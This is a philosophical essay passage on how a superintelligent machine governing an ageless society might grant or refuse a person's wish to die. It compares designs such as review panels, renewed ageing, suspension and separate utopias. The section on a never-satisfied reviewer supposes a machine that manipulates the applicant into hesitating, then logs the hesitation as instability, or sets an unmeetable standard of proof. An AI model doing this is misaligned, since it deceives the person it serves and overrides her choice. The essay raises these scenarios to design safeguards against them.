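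Sen had dealt with a similar proposal much earlier. Hillinger and Lapham claimed that liberalism does not apply once one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that such a liberalism, which he called an "empty box", would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected to what she did.

He was right, but a personal sphere can't include everything a person might want to do either. If Mara had a young daughter, she might have to wait, because the girl would be entitled to her care in a way that a grieving friend is not. So the limits of the sphere depend on what others are entitled to, not on how deeply her choice affects them.

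Treating rights as moves makes this easier to express. Mara's right then covers only whether the repairs to her body continue, and everything else can change in response. Her friend's grief is a consequence of her move and doesn't disqualify it. But Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set aside how a society decides which moves to permit, so their theory can't show that Mara should be permitted this one.

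People may not even agree on what Mara is doing. She may call it ending a treatment, her friend may call it desertion, and a stranger may call it the destruction of something sacred. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung extended Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events differently, and proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle.

A more useful test may be what the machine has to do to each person to satisfy the other. It has to work on Mara's body every day against her will to give her friend what he wants, but it can give Mara what she wants without touching him. That difference remains however much he grieves and whatever either of them calls her decision, and it is a good reason to put the decision in her sphere rather than his. The reason is weaker if she is permanently ageless and has no repairs to refuse.

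## Forms an exemption could take

Even if Mara's death belongs to her personal sphere, someone has to decide what the machine will do when she asks to die. An exemption is a rule that lets an individual die although the collective will favours everyone's survival. The designers could write this rule in several ways, and the choice matters most in case 1, where Mara is making a mistake.

### Standing aside and helping

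Under the simplest exemption, the machine stops repairing her body when she asks and doesn't prevent her death. This lets her die in case 2. In case 3 it follows her actual wish, even if she would have wanted to live had she met different people. In case 1 she may die while her friend is on his way home. The machine could tell her about him first, and it would be callous not to, but if it only stands aside, it can't make her wait until she has listened. It also couldn't hold back someone in a sudden crisis who would be glad of help a week later, so a humane exemption has to include more than standing aside.

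In a second design, the machine also helps her die. She needs this help only if she is permanently ageless and so has no repairs to refuse. This design lets her die in case 2 whatever anyone has done to her body, but it also makes a mistake in case 1 easier to carry out, and her neighbours may object to the machine helping her die in their name.

The designers could limit the help to undoing what earlier treatment did to her, so that the machine would only let her age again. People who couldn't accept a machine that ends lives might accept one that returns a body to its former state.

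### What counts as not interfering

In Mara's world nobody dies unless the machine allows it, so "not interfering" has no meaning until someone specifies what to compare the machine's conduct with. The meaning is clear in a world where people die unless someone saves them, because not interfering there means not saving them.

If the baseline is how things normally go in her world, repairs are normal and stopping them counts as interference by the machine. A machine that didn't interfere would then keep repairing her forever, and the first exemption would become a ban on her dying.

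The designers could instead use the world as it would have been without the machine as the baseline. Mara would have died more than three centuries ago, so by this standard the machine has interfered with her ever since. But it has interfered just as much with Ben, who is delighted by it. Applying the baseline would also have odd results, because a machine that tried to restore the old world around Mara would have to bring back infections and accidents she never asked for.

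A third baseline depends on whose body it is. In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote a series of posts on what he called boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell, the fence around a garden or the border of a country. He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its boundary and its environment. The boundary has an active part, through which the system affects the world, and a passive part, through which the world affects the system. It holds to the extent that the inside and the environment affect each other only through it. Critch thinks boundaries help to explain what each party can fall back on when a negotiation fails, which is keeping to its own side.

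In Mara's case, this means the machine leaves her body alone if she and her neighbours can't agree. The repairs cross her boundary, so they need her permission. Ben's repairs can continue because he has given permission.

Cederborg objects to this use of boundaries because billions of people have no fallback they would all accept. His fanatics would reject any that left heretics in peace, and a neighbour who regards every death as an abomination would reject one that lets Mara die. Cederborg is probably right, but a fallback can be fair even if some people reject it. Someone who rejects it because it gives him no power over Mara's body hasn't shown that it is unfair to him.

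A more practical difficulty is deciding where Mara's boundary runs. After 370 years, the tiny devices that repair her may live permanently in her blood, and they may be as much a part of her as a pacemaker is of a patient today. If she is permanently ageless, nothing crosses her boundary. The machine could also make her surroundings so safe that she couldn't come to harm, without touching her. In each case, it would respect her boundary but she would still be unable to die.

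So the baseline also has to account for what Mara can bring about by her own decisions. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay on how the strong should help the weak, Yudkowsky warns against help so strong that it removes the link between a good outcome and a person's own choices. If a machine keeps everyone alive whatever they decide, their survival no longer depends on their choices. The designers could say that the machine interferes with Mara if it leaves her less able to end her life by a considered decision than she would have been without it. This definition covers the permanently ageless Mara and the padded world. It doesn't require the machine to restore every old danger or make dying quick, because a slow and well-informed route would also make her survival depend on her choice.

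### Growing old again

Ageing is one such route, and a third design allows it. Mara may refuse the treatment that stops ageing, or have it reversed if it is permanent. If her body is like that of a thirty-year-old today and starts ageing at today's pace, she has about fifty years left, an eighth of the time she has already lived. She can restart treatment at any time.

In case 1, her friend has decades to come home. If she wrongly thinks that nothing will interest her again, she has time for the twenty years of mathematics that would prove her wrong, though nobody can make her study it. In case 3, she can live through many of the experiences that might lead her to choose life or death before anything becomes irreversible. If she wants to die only because death is forbidden, permission to age may end the wish when she has aged only a little.

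Case 2 is harder on her because she can die only after a long decline, which she may dread and could have avoided under the first two designs. The machine could relieve her pain and treat her illnesses while letting her age, but someone would have to decide which organ failures count as illness and which as aging. Her mind might also fail before her body does, so she should decide beforehand whether the machine may restart the treatment if she can no longer make that choice.

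Under this design, Ben watches her grow old, in a world where he may never have seen anyone do so. He also has fifty years to argue with her and say goodbye.

### Waiting and review

A fourth design would let Mara die sooner, after a fixed wait and a review of whether her wish is stable and free from pressure. The wait is justified because most wishes to die will probably pass, which also justifies protecting people in a crisis today. The review can reveal problems that waiting alone would not, such as a relative who wants her house.

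In case 1, the reviewer learns that she thinks her friend is dead and tells her the truth. If she then withdraws her request, the design has worked well. If she hears everything and still disagrees, her wish is mistaken but may be stable and free, so a reviewer who keeps to the stated test has to grant her request. In case 2, she passes the test.

The outcome in case 3 depends on which of Mara's wishes the reviewer examines. Her actual wish to die may have lasted for decades even though her extrapolated wish is unsettled. A reviewer who requires a settled extrapolated wish will refuse her for as long as her future stays open, while one who asks only whether she has kept to her decision will let her die. The permission should also have no expiry date, so that if being allowed to die changed Mara's mind, she could keep the permission and carry on living.

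Someone also has to do the reviewing. In the discussion of Tamsin Leake's story *everything is okay*, which describes a utopia in the care of a superintelligence called Elua, a reader worries about people who alter their own minds, go mad and suffer terribly. The reader suggests that each person choose a few trusted people, such as her partner, mother and best friend. If they all agreed, they could restore her from a copy saved before the change, even against her will, and the saved copy might make the final decision.

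Leake replies that the person would go on suffering if her friends couldn't agree, and that a past self is just another third party. Leake would rather trust Elua to rescue her. The reader would trust a superintelligence as good as Elua, but distrusts powerful central systems by default and would rather rely on friends, perhaps with two of three votes being enough.

If each of three friends independently had a 70% chance of agreeing to let Mara die, all three would agree about 34% of the time (0.7³), and a majority would agree about 78% of the time. If the decision had to be unanimous, Ben alone could keep her alive. But if Mara chooses the panel, she can leave Ben out and pick three people who already agree with her, so the review would give her little protection.

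### A reviewer who is never satisfied

If the machine does the reviewing itself, the opposite danger is that it could refuse Mara for ever without lying, because it serves a collective will that favours everyone's survival.

An exemption could take the form of repeated checks on whether the wish to die is settled. Even if the test wrongly fails a settled wish only 5% of the time, Mara's chance of passing it every year for fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, assuming the errors are independent. The machine could also cause her to hesitate, for example by introducing her to someone she is likely to be drawn to shortly before each review, and then record the hesitation as instability.

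An exemption could also be a standard of proof too high for anyone to meet. If a machine treats a mistaken death as 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, it should approve a request only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the wish is settled (1,000 ÷ 1,001). If it could never be more than 99% sure about an individual, it would refuse everybody, including people whose wishes were completely settled.

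The reviewer could also define stability so strictly that no wish qualifies. Some experience would probably change Mara's mind, and the machine may be able to identify it. But some experience would probably also make Anna want to die, and nobody concludes from this that her wish to live is unstable.

The designers can guard against all this by requiring the reviewer to give a particular reason for refusing: a fact Mara hasn't heard, a person who is pressing her, or an impairment of her judgment. They can fix the number of checks in advance and set a deadline after which she has permission unless the reviewer has found such a reason. One extension might be sensible if signs of coercion take time to investigate. But with a deadline, a slow reviewer could let someone die whom a better one would have protected.

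Independent review is harder to arrange than a deadline, because even a human panel that did not answer to the collective will would depend on the machine for its evidence. Only the machine can examine a mind in enough detail. Mara would need an adviser of comparable ability, loyal only to her, who could see the same evidence and dispute it. The panel should also publish how many people apply and how many it approves. If thousands of people applied over several centuries and the panel approved none of them, the exemption would most likely be a ban in practice.

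### Sleep instead of death

Under a fifth design, the machine might suspend Mara, without dreams or any sense of time passing, and, when she wakes, ask her again whether she wants to die.

Suspension helps in case 1 if the facts change while she sleeps, as when her friend's ship comes in. It doesn't change her belief that life has become dull, since she learns nothing while suspended. In case 3 it keeps her choice open but doesn't help her make it. In case 2 she wakes up and gives the same answer, because the machine gave her a rest when she wanted her life to end.

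If the machine keeps her asleep except for one day every thousand years, she will be awake for only 1,000 days, or less than three years, of the next million years. Under an ordinary ban she would have to live through all of them. Anyone who wants to keep her alive only because death is irreversible should therefore prefer suspension, which can be undone at any time and gives her very little unwanted life. A defender who insists that she stay awake must have another reason, perhaps that he wants her company.

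The machine could go further and wake her only in circumstances she had listed beforehand. Mara might find that as good as death if she simply wants no more experiences, but it would not satisfy her if she thinks a life should have an ending, because somebody would still have the power to wake her.

The same is true of saved copies. Suppose the machine lets Mara die and then revives a copy it made when she was 300, before she wanted to die. Ben has his friend back, without her memories of the last hundred years. If the copy is Mara, the machine has reversed her death against her instructions. If the copy is someone else, the machine has used Mara's memories to make a new person without Mara's permission. Leake's remark about past selves applies because Mara at 300 had no more right than Ben to decide for Mara at 400.

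### A domain of her own

Under a sixth design, Mara moves to a place where the shared rule doesn't apply, instead of getting an exception to it as in the other designs. Yampolskiy (2019) proposed separate simulated universes for individuals, so that designers wouldn't have to combine everyone's values. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) proposes a related plan, whose name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person has an AI advocate that extrapolates her wishes and builds her utopia, and people who want to live together can pool their resources. A few rules that apply everywhere forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon.

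In the comments, Roko and Cederborg argue at length about how residents might hurt one another, but they don't discuss a resident who wants to die. None of the rules they discuss forbids dying, so in case 2 Mara could presumably arrange her utopia to allow it. In case 1 her own advocate, rather than her neighbours, might stop her. If it follows her extrapolated wish, it may build a utopia she can't leave, and she will be as trapped as before. In case 3 her advocate has no settled wish to follow, so she can die only if it goes by what she says.

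Leake's discussion of *everything is okay* is more explicit about what people may do. Leake favours letting people do things by default, but sets one firm limit, which is that nobody may enter a "sufficiently bad hell". When someone seems to be suffering too much, the machine should restore an earlier version of her, end her life, or do whatever acceptable thing comes closest to what she would want. Leake gives no rule there for a healthy person who wants to die, but the default seems to let Mara die, and the machine does not have to preserve life in every case, since it may end one to stop extreme suffering. Leake would also have no new children in this utopia, only copies of existing people, so fewer residents would have a dependent child as a reason to delay death.

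A separate domain protects Mara only as long as outsiders can't change its rules. Roko expects people to haggle over universal rights in other people's utopias, and admits to having no fully satisfactory answer. A ban on dying anywhere is the sort of universal rule that well-meaning neighbours would ask for.

As a tentative remedy, Roko proposes that anyone can prevent another person's computation by giving up the same amount of resources that person puts into it, with both amounts destroyed. Cederborg replies that some people have hardly any use for their resources. If everyone had an equal share, ten such people could wipe out nine others by each giving up nine-tenths of what they had.

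Under this remedy, whether Ben can block Mara's death depends, strangely, on how she would die. If she lives in a simulation and dying only means that the computations sustaining her stop, Ben has nothing to block. But if her utopia has to run a short procedure to let her die, that procedure may use so little computation that Ben would have enough resources to block it every day forever. The resources Ben must give up to block a computation depend on its size, not on how much it matters to the person who wants it.

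Roko also suggests hiding utopias from one another, except for checks on matters such as whether anyone is being tortured. An advocate could not act against a person it didn't know existed. Cederborg answers that this would mean erasing people's memories, including those of every conversation about the hidden person. Erasing Ben's memories of Mara would spare him grief, but it would take more from him than her death would, because he would lose three hundred years of friendship and other parts of his past would stop making sense.

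Cederborg's main complaint about separate utopias also applies to personal boundaries. A clever machine can get around rules meant to contain it if the people who wrote them missed a single gap. He would prefer to give each person influence over which wishes about her the machines adopt. Mara's safety shouldn't depend on a boundary between her and eight billion advocates who want her to live. She wouldn't need that boundary if the machine did not aim to keep her alive against her will.

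### No exemption

The designers might decide that every exemption is too dangerous. Yudkowsky's essay *Devil's Offers* (2008) is about dangerous powers, such as editing one's own mind, in a world with a superintelligence. According to the summary in MinibearRex's repost (2013), in some environments one failure of resolve in a lifetime can leave a person permanently addicted or damaged. Staying safe there takes a constant stern will, which may not be much fun.

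A person who doesn't age has far more years in which a crisis could occur. If Anna, who wants to live, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a crisis in which she would use an available way to die, her risk of dying this way is about 0.5% over fifty years and about 63% over 10,000 years. A way to die that is always available and works at once could therefore kill most of the people who wanted to live, which is a very good argument against simply not intervening.

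This argument is much weaker against an exemption that requires a wait and a review. If help and time resolved all but one in a thousand of those crises, Anna's risk over 10,000 years would fall to about 0.1%, though it would keep growing over millions of years. But if someone still wants to die after ten years of help and good information, a single lapse of resolve doesn't explain the wish.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes between forbidding people dangerous powers that they have grown into and offering them such powers from above as an untimely gift. He has reservations about both, but compares only the gift to a devil's offer. Since the machine took away Mara's ability to die, an exemption that lets her age again returns something she would otherwise have had. A machine that approached people unprompted to ask whether they would like to die would be much closer to the devil's offer.

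In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. His example is a computer game with an easy corridor always in view, which would make the game less fun even for a player who refused to use it. Like Velleman's argument about unwanted invitations, this is a reason to be careful about how the machine presents the option. The machine could explain the exemption once to every adult and never raise it again, and it could keep applications private so that nobody had to explain why she hadn't applied.

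One reader answered Yudkowsky with a milder rule. The machine would refuse to help with decisions whose results would predictably horrify the people affected, including complete self-destruction, but it wouldn't stop a person from carrying them out without its help. Another reader couldn't see how to tell which results were horrifying enough. For Mara the bigger problem is that the machine may have left her unable to die without its help, so the rule would amount to a ban unless it came with the right baseline. The first reader also pointed out that people who fear temptation can ask the machine to restrain them. Anna could give up her own exemption, for a century at a time, without giving up Mara's.

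With no exemption, Mara has to live in all three cases, which protects her from her mistake in case 1 but leaves her no way to die in case 2.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Is she protected if her wish is mistaken? | Can she die if it is not? | What do others bear? | Who can repeal the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine stands aside | Only if she heeds a warning | Yes, unless she is permanently ageless | Grief, perhaps sudden | The collective will |
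| It also helps | Less, because dying is easier | Yes | Grief, and a share in the act if it is done in their name | The collective will |
| She may age again | Yes, for decades | Yes, after a long decline | Watching her grow old | The collective will, by forcing treatment on her |
| Wait and review | Yes, against ignorance, pressure and impulse | Yes, if the reviewer is fair | Grief, with time to prepare | The collective will openly, or the reviewer by raising the standard |
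| Suspension | Yes, though sleep teaches her nothing | No, if she wants an ending | Her absence, and doubt about her return | Whoever controls her waking |
| A separate domain | Only if her advocate can delay her | Yes, if the baseline rules and her advocate allow it | Separation, perhaps lost memories | Whoever can change the baseline rules |
| No exemption | Yes | No | Loss of the option for everyone | There is none, though humanity could lift the ban |

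The designs that protect Mara best from a mistake are slow, which leaves more time for someone to repeal them. If the collective will had a 2% chance each year of abolishing the exemption, she would have an 18% chance of losing it during a ten-year wait and about a 64% chance during fifty years of ageing. Humanity may need to change the rules, for instance if the very old turned out to be under pressure to apply. But it could change them only for future applicants and let those who had already begun finish under the old rules.

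Two of the designs also work better together. If Mara may age again without anyone's approval, a reviewer who unreasonably refuses her a quicker death can delay her death by decades but can't prevent it. Someone who stops the treatment in despair still has decades to get help and change her mind.
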